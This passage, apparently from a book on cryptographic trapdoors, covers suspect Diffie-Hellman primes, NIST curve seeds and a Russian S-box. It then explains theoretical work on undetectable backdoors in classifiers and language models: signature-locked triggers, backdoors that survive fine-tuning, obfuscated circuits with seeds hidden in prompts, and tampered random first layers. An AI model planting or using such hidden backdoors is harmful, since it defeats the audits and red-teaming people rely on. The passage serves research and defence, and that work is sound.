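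The search did find primes whose special form is plainly visible. In 2015, 150 web servers used 2⁵¹² − 38,117, which the team broke in 215 minutes on 1,288 cores, and another 170 used 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1,093,337. LibTomCrypt, a free cryptographic library, also includes several primes of special form, apparently to make the arithmetic faster. A visible special form is therefore not evidence of bad intent, though it still makes the prime weaker.

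Users rarely have any record of how their primes were made. Apache 2.2 included a 1024-bit prime with no seed, and 37% of the million most popular sites supported it. OpenSSL doesn't print seeds by default when it generates primes. The International Association for Cryptologic Research held its 2015 board election on Helios, a voting system whose default prime has no documented origin. Java, by contrast, lists seeds alongside its built-in primes. Because documentation is so rare, an unexplained prime would not make anyone suspicious.

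A server's operator can generate a new prime instead of using a shared one, so an attacker must repeat the precomputation for that server alone. But in ordinary web encryption the server chooses the prime and the browser has to accept it on trust, so a new prime gives visitors no more protection against a dishonest operator or software supplier. Operators also make mistakes. Among about 70,000 supposed primes, Adrian and colleagues found nine that were not prime, and they recovered the full secret exponents of 159 servers that had combined badly chosen primes with short exponents.

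A browser could prevent this last attack by accepting only "safe" primes, for which (p − 1)/2 is also prime. That would not rule out trapdoors, because a safe prime can also have a special form. For example, 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1,093,337 is a safe prime whose special form is plainly visible.

### The RFC 5114 groups

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many internet standards in numbered documents called RFCs. RFC 5114, *Additional Diffie-Hellman Groups for Use with IETF Standards* (Lepinski and Kent, 2008), lists eight sets of Diffie-Hellman parameters so that developers can use the same ones in different protocols. Three of them, numbered 22, 23 and 24 in VPN software, are based on a 1024-bit prime and two 2048-bit primes, respectively. All three sets came from NIST, and as Fried and colleagues point out, neither RFC 5114 nor NIST's test data includes the seeds used to generate the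 primes.

In October 2016, after Fried and colleagues had posted their results, an IETF mailing list discussed what to do about the groups in RFC 5114. Stephen Kent, who co-wrote the RFC, said he did not know how NIST had generated the values. As he remembered it, a developer had wanted to support the groups in a product, and writing them up had seemed an easy way for his co-author to learn how RFCs work. The RFC had publicized the primes without anybody checking where they came from. By then, more than 900,000 web servers, 2.25% of those scanned, chose one of the groups, and 13% of VPN servers supported them.

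Kent opposed an outright ban. He argued that the possibility of an undetectable trapdoor is not proof that anyone planted one, that only one of the three primes was as short as the one in the experiment, and that a ban might put vendors in conflict with US certification rules. For VPN software, *Algorithm Implementation Requirements and Usage Guidance for the Internet Key Exchange Protocol* (Nir, Kivinen and colleagues, 2017) banned the 1024-bit group and advised against the other two, partly because the missing seeds had reduced trust in them.

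They also wrote that the groups had never seen wide deployment, which is hard to reconcile with support on 13% of VPN servers. In the mailing-list thread *IPsec DH parameters, other flaws (fwd)*, a developer of libreswan, an open-source VPN program, later commented that people had used this argument against the 2048-bit groups to avoid discussing trustworthiness. Libreswan disabled all three groups as soon as the new guidance came out.

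Kent was right that nobody had shown these primes to be trapdoored, but waiting for proof makes little sense when the best known search for a trapdoor is impractical and developers have other primes to use. If NIST still has the seeds, publishing them would remove most of the doubt.

### What longer primes solve

NIST has recommended primes of at least 2048 bits since 2010. The 2017 guidance from Nir and colleagues requires VPN software to support a standard 2048-bit prime called Group 14, advises against 1024-bit and 1536-bit primes, and forbids 768-bit primes. It covers only IKEv2, because most IKEv1 software no longer receives updates. The IETF formally retired IKEv1 in April 2023 with *Deprecation of the Internet Key Exchange Version 1 (IKEv1) Protocol* (Wouters, 2023).

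A 2048-bit prime with no hidden trapdoor should be long enough. Adrian and colleagues estimate that precomputation would be about a billion times harder than for 1024 bits, which makes it infeasible unless somebody finds a much better algorithm. But switching to a longer prime does not protect old traffic. Anyone who recorded connections made with a 1024-bit prime can decrypt them years later, once the precomputation for that prime is complete.

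A trapdoored 2048-bit prime gives much less protection than an honest one. Fried and colleagues estimate that its maker would need about 6.4 billion core-years to break it, 16 million times what they used on their own prime. They think this is beyond any attacker in the near future, though they describe comparisons at such sizes as educated guesses. But 6.4 billion core-years is only about a thousand times the 2019 estimate for an honest 1024-bit prime, and roughly a millionth of what an honest 2048-bit prime should take. Fried and colleagues therefore want standards bodies to publish seeds for long primes too, or to derive the primes from well-known numbers, as the designers of the newer RFC 7919 groups did with e.

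Adrian and colleagues would rather drop these primes and run Diffie-Hellman on elliptic curves, where precomputation helps an attacker much less. But elliptic curves also depend on shared constants. In 2015 the most widely supported curves came from NIST, and many people distrusted them because the NSA had influenced their design, although nobody had found a weakness.

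## Choosing constants so that others can check them

A designer can explain a constant by publishing a recipe for it, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and check the result. A match shows that the recipe produces the constant, but the designer may have tried a million recipes in private and published one that gave a weak constant.

Most of the argument about such recipes concerns elliptic curves. Many standard curves have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b modulo a prime p, so once p is fixed the designer only has to explain b. Mathematicians know several kinds of weak curve, such as those with exactly p points, and standards exclude them. The fear is that a designer knows of another, unpublished kind.

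Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, studied how easily such a designer could get a weak curve accepted. They had no secret weakness to use, so they substituted a harmless pattern, the string BADA55 in a curve's coefficients (hexadecimal numbers use the letters A to F as digits). The French security agency ANSSI and China's cryptography regulator had both published curves without explaining how they chose b. If the public accepts that, the designer can pick b freely. The team needed 78 minutes on one processor core to find a curve that contained their pattern and passed every public security test.

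### A published seed

NIST's curves come with a partial explanation. For each one, NIST published a 160-bit number called a seed and a rule that links the seed to b. The rule uses the hash function SHA-1, which turns any input into a scrambled number of fixed length. Computing a hash takes almost no time, but working backwards from a chosen output to an input is impractical. To check a curve, a user hashes the seed and the next one or two numbers, joins the results into a number c, and confirms that b²c leaves the same remainder as −27 when divided by the curve's prime.

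This check proves that nobody chose b first and then found a seed to match. Bernstein and Lange (2024), in *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography*, argue that it shows only that b came out of a hash function, not that the parameters were random, as the American standards body ANSI claimed. A designer who can recognise weak curves can hash seeds until one gives a weak curve. The cryptographer Mike Scott made this objection in 1999, shortly after NIST announced the curves. He wrote that if the designers knew of a weakness in one curve in a million, they could generate a million seeds and publish the one that worked.

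Bernstein and colleagues ran such a search for a much rarer target, a b beginning with BADA55EC, which occurs about once in 2³² (four billion) tries. Only about one curve in 2¹⁵ also passes their security tests, so the search needs roughly 2⁴⁷ hashes. That should take about six hours on 41 graphics cards, each computing 170 million hashes a second, and they found a 256-bit curve within seven. They made the search faster by replacing SHA-1 with a newer hash function and simplifying the rule relating the seed to b, but a standards committee could have defended both changes as improvements.

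### Digits of π and e

A designer can give up the free choice of seed by using the digits of a famous number. Cryptographers call constants chosen this way nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers, after the magician's gesture. The hash function MD5 uses sines of whole numbers, and the later SHA-2 uses cube roots of small primes.

RFC 7919 (Gillmor, 2016) applies the idea to Diffie-Hellman primes. Each prime begins and ends with 64 binary ones. The bits in between come from e, plus the smallest whole number that makes the result a safe prime. For the 2048-bit prime that number is 560,316, and anyone can check that no smaller one works.

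Deriving a prime from famous digits is strong evidence that it has no trapdoor, because trapdoored primes are so rare that a designer who secretly tried a billion formulas would have practically no chance of finding one. Famous digits give much less assurance against a weakness that affects one curve in a million, since a computer can easily try a million formulas.

### Counting the designer's choices

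Suppose a designer has twenty yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use π or e, whether to include the digits before the decimal point, and whether to put a counter before or after the digits. These allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 recipes for generating a curve, each of which may look reasonable. If a weakness affects one acceptable curve in a million, the chance that no recipe gives a weak curve is 0.999999^1,048,576, or about 0.35, so the designer has about a 65% chance of finding at least one that does.

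*Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives the probability that at least one of N candidates is weak as 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, where ε is the share of curves with the weakness. The formula assumes that the candidates behave like independent draws. Ten more yes-or-no decisions would give about a billion recipes, and roughly a thousand of them would produce weak curves.

Bernstein and colleagues showed that real designers have this much freedom. They started from the method of Brainpool, a German consortium that had objected to NIST's unexplained seeds. Brainpool hashed digits of e, counting upwards until a curve passed its tests. Bernstein's team listed variations on this method that a committee could defend.

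| Decision | Options they used |
|---|---|
| Natural constant, such as π, √2 or cos(1), or its reciprocal | about 34 |
| Which bits to take, and whether to round them | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 |
| Length of the hash input | 6 |
| Byte order | 2 |
| How to get two coefficients from one seed | 8 |

These multiply to nearly 900,000, close to the team's figure of about 2²⁰. BADA55 should appear in a 128-digit coefficient about once in 2¹⁷ curves, so the team could expect around eight such curves.

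They presented one of the hits and justified its design as if they had chosen it honestly. Brainpool had used e and π, and MD5 had used sin(1), so they used cos(1). They replaced the outdated SHA-1 with the strongest version of its newest successor, and dropped a complicated step from Brainpool's search. The result is simpler than Brainpool's method, and nothing in it looks suspicious. In the team's experience, people who see a single method notice only a few of the alternatives and can't imagine that there could be a million.

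A published method also protects nobody unless somebody runs it. When the team ran the method in Brainpool's 2005 standard, it failed to produce any of the standard's curves shorter than 512 bits. They found no mention of the error in Brainpool's publications. Manfred Lochter and Johannes Merkle published a different method in 2010 as RFC 5639, and neuromancer.sk, a reference site for standard curves, confirms that this one does reproduce the curves. The mismatch looks like a mistake, but anybody who had run the 2005 method would have found it.

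### Criteria that leave less to choose

Some designers drop the hash function and take the smallest b that meets a published list of requirements. *ECC NUMS Curves and Curve Generation* (2014), a draft standard based on work by Microsoft researchers, requires a simple, deterministic procedure with no secret or random inputs. A user can then check that every smaller b fails.

But the designer still writes the list, and so chooses the size and shape of p, the form of the curve's equation, how many points the curve may have, and even whether to choose p or b first. Bernstein and colleagues counted 294,912 combinations of such choices that a designer could easily justify.

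They also considered a public that accepts only the fastest secure curve. The best-known candidate is Curve25519, which uses the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19 and has set speed records on many kinds of chip. A dishonest designer would have to beat it in benchmarks that anyone can repeat. They estimated that fewer than 80 primes are fast enough to compete and that the designer could vary the security requirements in 12 ways, which leaves fewer than 960 curves to choose from.

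| What the public accepts | Curves the designer can choose from | Chance of including a one-in-a-million weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A hashed seed | as many as the designer can afford to test | close to certain |
| Hashed digits of a famous number | about 1,050,000 | 65% |
| The smallest b that meets published criteria | 294,912 | 26% |
| The fastest secure curve | fewer than 960 | under 0.1% |

Bernstein designed Curve25519, so he had an interest in the result of this comparison, though anyone can dispute the counts. They are rough because nobody knows exactly which justifications a committee would believe. The team left out many options for the famous digits, and estimates that also varying the prime and the curve's shape would raise that count above 2³⁰. The team knows of no proposal that leaves only one possible curve.

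Bernstein and Lange use "rigidity" to mean how little freedom a procedure leaves in choosing constants. The *Rigidity* page of their SafeCurves website makes it a condition for calling a curve safe. They reject NIST's curves as not rigid enough and accept Brainpool's, but have since wondered whether the condition is too lenient, given the number of possible Brainpool-like recipes.

### Where the NIST seeds came from

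Jerry Solinas produced the seeds that NSA supplied for NIST's curves. In emails from 2014 and 2015, which Bernstein and Lange published, he wrote that his team had hashed a humorous message along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", probably with a counter. Neither he nor Bob Reiter, who wrote the code, could remember the exact words, and they found no archive. If this is right, Certicom was wrong to claim, in a standard that copied the curves, that the seeds had been picked at random.

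Solinas died in early 2023. That October, a prize was offered for recovering the lost messages, as Schneier reported in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023). In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda promises $12,288, or three times as much if the winner gives it to charity. Half goes to the first person to recover any of the five messages and half to the first to recover them all. *Supercharging the NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds Bounty* describes an effort by members of the Ethereum cryptocurrency community to raise more money for the P-256 seed.

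In July 2026 Valsorda's page still listed neither a winner nor a cancellation. He has promised six months' notice before cancelling, so the prize should stay open into 2027 unless somebody finds the messages first. Bernstein and Lange tried many variations on Solinas's examples and gave up.

Solinas thought the message would prove NSA's innocence. Bernstein and Lange disagree, because a dishonest designer can try many messages as easily as many random numbers. In an office of 20 people there are 1,330 ways to name two or three of them, and choices of wording, punctuation, capitals and counter format raise the number of plausible messages far above a billion. Valsorda, who believes the curves are sound, also accepts that the messages would not be a complete guarantee.

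Recovering the text used to generate the seeds could still narrow the possibilities. Suppose all five seeds were derived from a single sentence, each with the first counter value that gave a usable curve. If NSA had tried a billion sentences, about a thousand would have put a one-in-a-million weakness into P-256, but the chance that any of them put one into both P-256 and P-384 would be only about one in a thousand. NSA could therefore have weakened one curve by choosing the sentence, but probably not several.

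Valsorda relies more on an argument by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes. NSA would have needed to know of an enormous class of weak curves to find one by trying seeds, and it is hard to believe that public researchers have missed such a class for 25 years. Bernstein and Lange reply that the experts who might find such a class are mostly busy with other problems.

They also show that the class could be much smaller than Koblitz and Menezes had claimed, perhaps 2⁶⁴ curves for a 256-bit prime instead of 2¹⁹². Their method uses isogenies, maps between curves with the same number of points, which can transfer the discrete logarithm problem from a seemingly sound curve to a weak one. Koblitz and Menezes answered that the search would take at least 2⁸⁶ bit operations, almost certainly too many for NSA in 1997. Bernstein and Lange estimate that the necessary chips would have cost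 a few hundred million dollars, about 10% of the agency's annual budget.

That makes a backdoor feasible, but nobody has shown that the weak class of curves exists. The case against the NIST curves also lacks emails and leaks like those that made the case against Dual EC so strong. The unexplained seeds are only slight evidence that these curves are weak, but they are a good reason to choose future constants differently.

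### Randomness that comes after the recipe

A designer who publishes the recipe before its random input exists gets only one attempt at generating the constants. CryptoExperts' *Million Dollar Curve* proposes generating a curve from the results of many national lotteries in February 2016. If the designers publish every detail before the draws, including what to do if a draw is cancelled, a weakness that affects one curve in a million has only a one-in-a-million chance of affecting theirs. To check the curve, an auditor needs a dated copy of the recipe and the official lottery results.

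The auditor also has to know that there was only one project. Someone who quietly registered a thousand recipes before the draws and publicised only the best one would raise the chance to about one in a thousand. Someone who could rig the last draw after seeing the others could also try many results.

Random curves still need testing. Bernstein and colleagues examined a sample of a million, and fewer than 1% had a suitable number of points. The recipe must therefore specify the tests and what happens when a curve fails. Otherwise, the designer can still choose between candidates.

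### Ceremonies that need one honest person

Some systems need constants calculated from a secret number. The cryptocurrency Zcash, for example, uses such constants to check hidden payments, and anyone who kept the secret could counterfeit coins. The people who make the constants can hold a ceremony in which they build the secret together, so that no one person ever has all of it.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol generate a constant together, using small numbers as in the earlier Dual EC example. They start with 5 and take all remainders after division by 23. Alice secretly picks 3 and publishes the remainder of 5³, which is 10. Bob picks 7 and raises Alice's 10 to that power, which gives 14. Carol picks 5 and raises Bob's 14 to that power, which gives 15. The final constant, 15, is the remainder of 5 raised to the power 3 × 7 × 5 = 105, but none of them knows all three factors. With numbers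 of realistic size, if any one of them picks a random secret and deletes it, the other two can't recover the full exponent.

Carol must also prove that she started from Bob's 14. Otherwise she could discard it, raise 5 to a power of her own choosing, and know the entire exponent. Each participant therefore publishes a proof of their step, which anyone can check later. The proofs can't show that anybody deleted their secret, so an outsider has to trust that at least one participant did. Someone who takes part and deletes their own secret doesn't have to trust the others.

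The rest of the system can still be faulty. Six people took part in Zcash's first ceremony in 2016. Two years later Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that developed Zcash, discovered that the procedure produced extra values. Anyone who had the ceremony's records could use these values to counterfeit coins, whether or not the six participants were honest.

### Hidden structure in a Russian standard

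Auditors can sometimes disprove a designer's account from the constant alone. Russia's standard hash function, Streebog, and its standard cipher, Kuznyechik, share a table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. The designers published the table without explaining how they made it. They later said they had searched at random for a table with good security properties and had not imposed any secret structure. Auditors could therefore check this account by comparing the table with random ones.

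Léo Perrin, Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko found two quite different ways to build the table from simpler parts. In *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (2019), Perrin later described a third, simpler construction that explained how the first two were related. Under a standard way of multiplying bytes, the 255 non-zero inputs fall into 17 groups of 15. The table sends 16 of these groups into 16 separate blocks of outputs and arranges every group in essentially the same way.

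There are about 2¹⁶⁸⁴ ways to arrange 256 bytes, and only about 2⁸³ of them have this structure, so a random table has it with probability about 2⁻¹⁶⁰¹. The designers almost certainly built the structure in, whatever they said about a random search. An auditor who checks enough patterns will eventually find one by accident, just as a designer who tries enough recipes will find a weak curve, but no realistic number of patterns or random searches could plausibly produce a match this unlikely.

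Structure alone does not make a table a backdoor. The corresponding table in AES, the most widely used cipher, comes from a short public formula, and designers often use structure to make a cipher cheaper to build into hardware. Perrin was concerned because another part of Streebog uses the same multiplication and interacts with the table's groups. Other researchers had already built demonstration ciphers with backdoors that rely on tables that keep groups of inputs together. To exploit the Russian table in a similar way, an attacker would have to follow the groups through every round of the cipher. Perrin did not find a way to do that, or any other attack that uses the structure.

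## A backdoor locked by a digital signature

Perrin found the structure in the Russian table by reading its 256 entries. A black-box auditor can't read a classifier's weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that such an auditor can never rule out a backdoor. Their first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier, and no realistic amount of testing will find it.

### A secret checksum

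In the first, simple version of the backdoor, the maker divides the numbers in the input into k groups and secretly picks "odd" or "even" for each group. The network counts how many numbers in each group are zero or above. If every count matches its group's secret choice, the sign of one particular input number decides the answer. Otherwise the network answers as usual.

Suppose there are four groups and the secret is odd, even, odd, odd. A loan application comes out as odd, odd, even, odd, so the second and third groups don't match. The key holder changes the sign of one number in each, and the check passes. Developers usually rescale inputs so that many are negative, and the key holder can pick numbers close to zero, where changing the sign makes little difference. An unaltered application has a 1 in 16 chance of passing.

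Each extra group halves that chance and requires the key holder to make at most one more change. With 40 groups there are 2⁴⁰ possible secrets, or about 1.1 trillion. An auditor who submits a million inputs a second, each with a different pattern of odd and even, needs about 13 days to try them all. With 128 groups, the same search takes about 10²⁵ years. Even an input that triggers the backdoor might go unnoticed, because a single strange answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

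The checksum has two weaknesses. Anyone who reads the network can find the secret pattern, and anyone who collects enough triggered inputs can work it out, because those inputs all share it.

### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature is a number that proves who approved a message. The signer has a secret signing key, which produces signatures, and a public verification key, which lets anyone check them. A signature is valid only for the message it was made for. Someone who has seen thousands of signed messages still can't sign a new one without the signing key.

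In the improved version, the model contains a verification key and splits every input into three parts: the content, one bit for the desired answer, and a space for a signature. If the space holds a valid signature on the other two parts, the model gives the desired answer. Otherwise it runs the original classifier. The backdoor key is the signing key, which never appears in the model.

An attacker can hide the signature in digits that barely affect the input. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) hides the message and signature in the lowest bits of certain pixels. A common type of signature has 512 bits, and a colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 numbers, so the signature would take up the lowest bit of about one number in 300. When the signature is valid, the model swaps the classifier's top score with the score of a wrong label, so it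 gives the wrong answer with the same confidence it had in its original answer.

### Why finding the trigger means forging a signature

Suppose an efficient program could take any model backdoored this way and find an input on which the model disagrees with the original classifier. A forger could then sign a message in a stranger's name by using the stranger's public verification key to backdoor any ordinary classifier and running the program on the result. The backdoored model disagrees with the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so the program's output would include the stranger's signature on a new message. If nobody can forge signatures efficiently, no such program exists.

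This proof requires only that one-way functions exist, which is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography. It also covers programs that read every weight, since the forger's program would have the whole model, including the verification key. An auditor may discover the backdoor by reading the weights, but reading them doesn't help the auditor trigger it.

Someone who can only submit inputs therefore gets the same answers from the backdoored model as from the original, so accuracy tests can't reveal the backdoor. Even with the simple 128-bit checksum, a test set of ten million items would have about a 3 in 10³² chance of containing a trigger. Van Harskamp (2025), in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, built two signature backdoors and reports that they did not affect accuracy.

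Robustness tests look for small changes to an input that flip the classifier's answer. Many do this by following the slope of the model's output towards a different answer. A signature with one wrong bit fails the check just as a random number does, so there is no slope to follow towards a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues consider an ideal training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers. A backdoored copy of such a classifier would pass every efficient black-box robustness test that the original passes, yet its maker could flip its answer to any input by changing a few of the input's digits.

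Red-teaming, in which people look for clever ways to provoke bad behaviour, has the same limit. Even if a red team finds many ordinary flaws and the developer fixes them all, the backdoor will still work.

The proof assumes that a black-box auditor sees only the model's answers. Checking a signature takes some computation, so an auditor who can also time the replies has information that the proof does not cover.

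### Why one triggered input does not reveal the next

The firm that sells "profile-cleaning" to loan applicants would not want its customers to clean other people's profiles. The signature backdoor prevents this because each signature fits only one application. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. The backdoors they plant through a model's random first layer lack it, because the key holder adds the same secret to every input. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find the secret, then use the backdoor on any application.

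Their definition of non-replicability compares two people. Alice has only the model, while Bob also has triggered versions of as many inputs as he likes. Both try to find two similar inputs that the model classifies differently, and Bob may not reuse a triggered input he was given. The backdoor is non-replicable if Bob's chance of succeeding is at most negligibly higher than Alice's. The comparison is necessary because most classifiers have some such pairs by accident, and Alice could find those too.

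In the proof, Alice recreates Bob's position by replacing the verification key in her copy of the model with one whose signing key she knows. She can then make all the triggered inputs she wants, so she could find anything that Bob could find without forging a signature.

An intruder with access to the model file could make the same replacement and gain their own backdoor, much as Juniper's intruder replaced Q. No black-box test would reveal the change.

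### Whether further training removes it

Customers often fine-tune a model, which means they continue training it on their own data. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the model's error and adjusts the weight to reduce that error. If tiny changes to a weight have no effect on the error, gradient descent does not change it.

Fine-tuning usually adjusts the rest of the model but not the weights of a signature check. The customer's data contain no valid signatures, so the check fails on every example. If its last unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, as many standard units do, small changes to the weights before it still leave the output at zero, so fine-tuning doesn't adjust them.

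Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a maker can modify any network with a yes-or-no output so that gradient descent cannot change its weights. The maker combines three copies of the network by majority vote. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, so the other two keep the output the same. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, and gradient descent leaves them all unchanged, however long it runs and whatever measure of error it uses.

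Both results depend on how the customer trains. The proof for the three copies handles one weight at a time, so it doesn't cover methods that disturb many weights at once, such as adding random noise to all of them. It also doesn't cover weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks weights directly, regardless of the model's answers. A customer whose model doesn't change at all during fine-tuning would have good reason to be suspicious, so a maker who wants to avoid attention would do better to freeze only the signature check.

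Deleting parts of the network may remove the backdoor where training fails to. Van Harskamp describes fine-pruning, which removes units that stay inactive on clean inputs and then retrains the rest. The unit that detects a valid signature is inactive on every clean input, so it is an obvious candidate for removal, although a maker could try to merge it with units the classifier needs.

Another option is distillation, in which the customer trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers. Ngo and colleagues point out that a watermark built from a signature check survives fine-tuning but not distillation. The same should be true of the backdoor, because ordinary answers contain no trace of it for the new model to learn. But the customer then has to pay for training, which they often hoped to avoid by using someone else's model.

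### What a reader of the weights can find

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues note that a white-box auditor could inspect the verification circuit directly. The circuit is harder to find if its maker has disguised it well.

One of Van Harskamp's two backdoors checks signatures made with RSA, a widely used scheme, in a separate function that anyone who reads the model's code can see. The other uses a scheme called Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar, whose check, like a neural network, consists mostly of matrix operations. He disguised the necessary hash function as a network too. He describes the result as hard to spot, but it has not been proven undetectable to a white-box auditor, who can read the model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly sketch a lattice-based check that fits into a four-layer network, but they could not prove that it is undetectable to such an auditor either.

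If an auditor finds the circuit, a bank that has kept its old loan applications can use the verification key inside it to check which of them carried valid signatures. The bank would then have a list of the times somebody used the backdoor. Investigators of Dual EC had no such list, because an eavesdropper who uses d leaves no mark on the traffic.

Finding a signature check does not prove bad intent. Ngo and colleagues propose the same design for honest purposes, such as proving who owns a stolen model or giving correct answers only to paying users. To judge intent, an auditor would have to examine what the model does after it receives a valid signature and ask the maker why nobody disclosed the check.

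In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) try to take the signature idea further, aiming for backdoors that an auditor cannot trigger even with full access to the weights. They do not claim that these backdoors are fully undetectable. The approach defeats audits that try to provoke the bad behaviour, but an auditor who recognises the circuit can still reject the model without seeing it misbehave.

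### Hiding the circuit by obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program to make it very hard to understand without changing what it does. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* uses a kind called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees that if two circuits have equal size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which of them an obfuscated circuit was made from.

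This guarantee does not apply directly, because a backdoored model and a clean one give different outputs on triggered inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered obfuscation and concluded that, used naively, it was not strong enough. The 2024 construction gets round the problem with a pseudorandom generator, here one that stretches a 128-bit seed into a 256-bit number. The maker picks a secret seed, stretches it, and stores the long number in the model. The backdoor opens only if the input contains a seed that stretches to the stored number. (It also requires a valid signature, which makes it non-replicable.)

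The proof compares three models, all obfuscated:

1. The clean model has no lock.
2. The dead-lock model stores a truly random 256-bit number. There are 2²⁵⁶ such numbers and only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the chance that any seed opens the lock is at most 2⁻¹²⁸.
3. The backdoored model stores a number that the maker stretched from a seed.

The dead lock almost certainly never opens, so the model containing it gives the same outputs as the clean model, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The dead-lock model differs from the backdoored one only in its stored number, which is random rather than output by the pseudorandom generator, and no efficient algorithm can detect that difference. An efficient detector that separated clean models from backdoored ones would therefore have to break either the obfuscation or the generator.

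To apply this to a neural network, the maker converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, adds the lock, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a neural network. An honest maker follows the same steps without adding the lock, but must pad the clean circuit to match the size of the backdoored one.

The version for language models also needs a way to hide the seed in a prompt. The paper assumes one exists and gives the example of a code where a typo stands for 1 and a correct spelling for 0. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need 128 words with about 64 typos, which any reader would notice, so a real attack would need a much better code. This version also leaves out the signature, so anyone who recovers the seed from one prompt can use it in others.

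Bogdanov and colleagues object to the requirement that honest models be obfuscated too. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* defends the requirement by arguing that obfuscation would let companies publish a model without revealing how it works or exposing private training data, much as Microsoft distributes Office without its source code. But the paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical and leaves testing weaker, practical kinds of obfuscation to others.

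For now, the objection is strong. Publishers of open models release ordinary weights, so a repository could refuse obfuscated ones. The objection would weaken if companies began to obfuscate their models to protect trade secrets. Obfuscation is meant to keep a buyer who has the weights from learning much more than they could from queries, and queries can't reveal a signature backdoor.

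## Tampered random numbers in a model's first layer

A signature check adds a circuit to the model, and an auditor who reads the weights might recognise it. Goldwasser and colleagues also found a way to plant a backdoor that adds no circuit. The trainer runs the agreed training program on the agreed data, and the finished model has the same size and layout as an honestly trained one. The trainer cheats only when choosing the random numbers for the first layer.

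### Random Fourier features

The backdoor works only if training leaves the random numbers in the first layer unchanged. One training method that does this is random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It takes far less computation than the older "kernel" methods it approximates, which classify an input by its similarity to known examples.

The first layer is a table of random numbers, G, with one row for each feature. To calculate a feature of an input x, the model multiplies each number in x by the matching number in that feature's row and adds up the products. It then adds a random offset b between 0 and 1, multiplies the result by 2π and takes the cosine. The formula for all the features is cos(2π(Gx + b)).

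In an untampered model, every number in G comes from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training keeps G and b fixed and only chooses a weight for each feature. The classifier outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of the features is positive and "no" if it is negative.

### Reversing every feature at once

The cosine in this formula repeats when the number inside the brackets grows by 1 and changes sign when it grows by ½ (cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)). Adding 1½, 2½ or −1½ also changes the sign, because each differs from ½ by a whole number.

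Suppose the trainer knows a backdoor key, a list of numbers s whose product with every row of G is a half-integer. Adding s to any input then flips the sign of every feature. The weighted sum also changes sign, so the classifier gives the opposite answer, whatever weights training produced.

For example, a model might have three inputs, three features, a key of (2, 0, 1), and offsets of zero. The trigger changes the input (1, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 1).

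| Row of G | Product with the key | Feature before | Feature after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 1.1, −0.3) | 0.5 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| (−0.9, 0.2, 0.3) | −1.5 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| (0.6, −0.7, 1.3) | 2.5 | 0.81 | −0.81 |

If training gave the features the weights 1, 1 and 2, the sum changes from 0.31 to −0.31, and a "yes" becomes a "no".

In the full construction the products are only close to half-integers, so each feature becomes almost exactly its negative. The small errors can add up, so an input whose weighted sum is very near zero might keep its answer. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the sum is never too close to zero. They also make the key sparse, so it changes only a small share of the input numbers.

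### Rows arranged in thin layers

Honestly sampled rows would not work with such a key, because the fractional parts of their products with it are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The trainer has to draw rows whose products fall near a half-integer, and the resulting table must still look normal.

Each row is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the input has numbers. Untampered rows form a round cloud. Tampered rows also look round from almost every direction, but along the direction of the key they lie in thin parallel layers, which researchers call Gaussian pancakes. If the key changes ten inputs, the layers are only about 0.16 standard deviations apart, so they barely change the averages, variances and correlations. An auditor could see the layers immediately by looking along the key's direction, but without the key would have to find that direction among all the possible ones.

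The belief that nobody can do this efficiently comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, or CLWE, which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced. A solver receives many pairs (y, z). Each y is a list of n standard normal numbers, and each z is a number between 0 and 1. There are two possibilities:

1. Every z is random and has nothing to do with its y.
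2. To get z, somebody multiplied y by a secret direction, scaled the product by a factor of at least 2√n, added a small random error and kept only the part after the decimal point.

For example, if the scaled product is 3.72 and the error is 0.01, z is 0.73. The CLWE assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two possibilities meaningfully better than by guessing. Keeping only the lists y whose z falls near a chosen value produces pancakes. Bruna and colleagues chose values near 0, and Goldwasser and colleagues adapted the idea to values near ½ so that the cosine would change sign.

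Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solver for CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, including the hardest ones. They pointed out that this could also be a new way to attack lattice problems. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) then gave a proof that doesn't need a quantum computer. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) lists public-key encryption among the things researchers have since built from pancakes, so cryptographers also have reason to look for an efficient way to detect the layers.

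### What the proof covers

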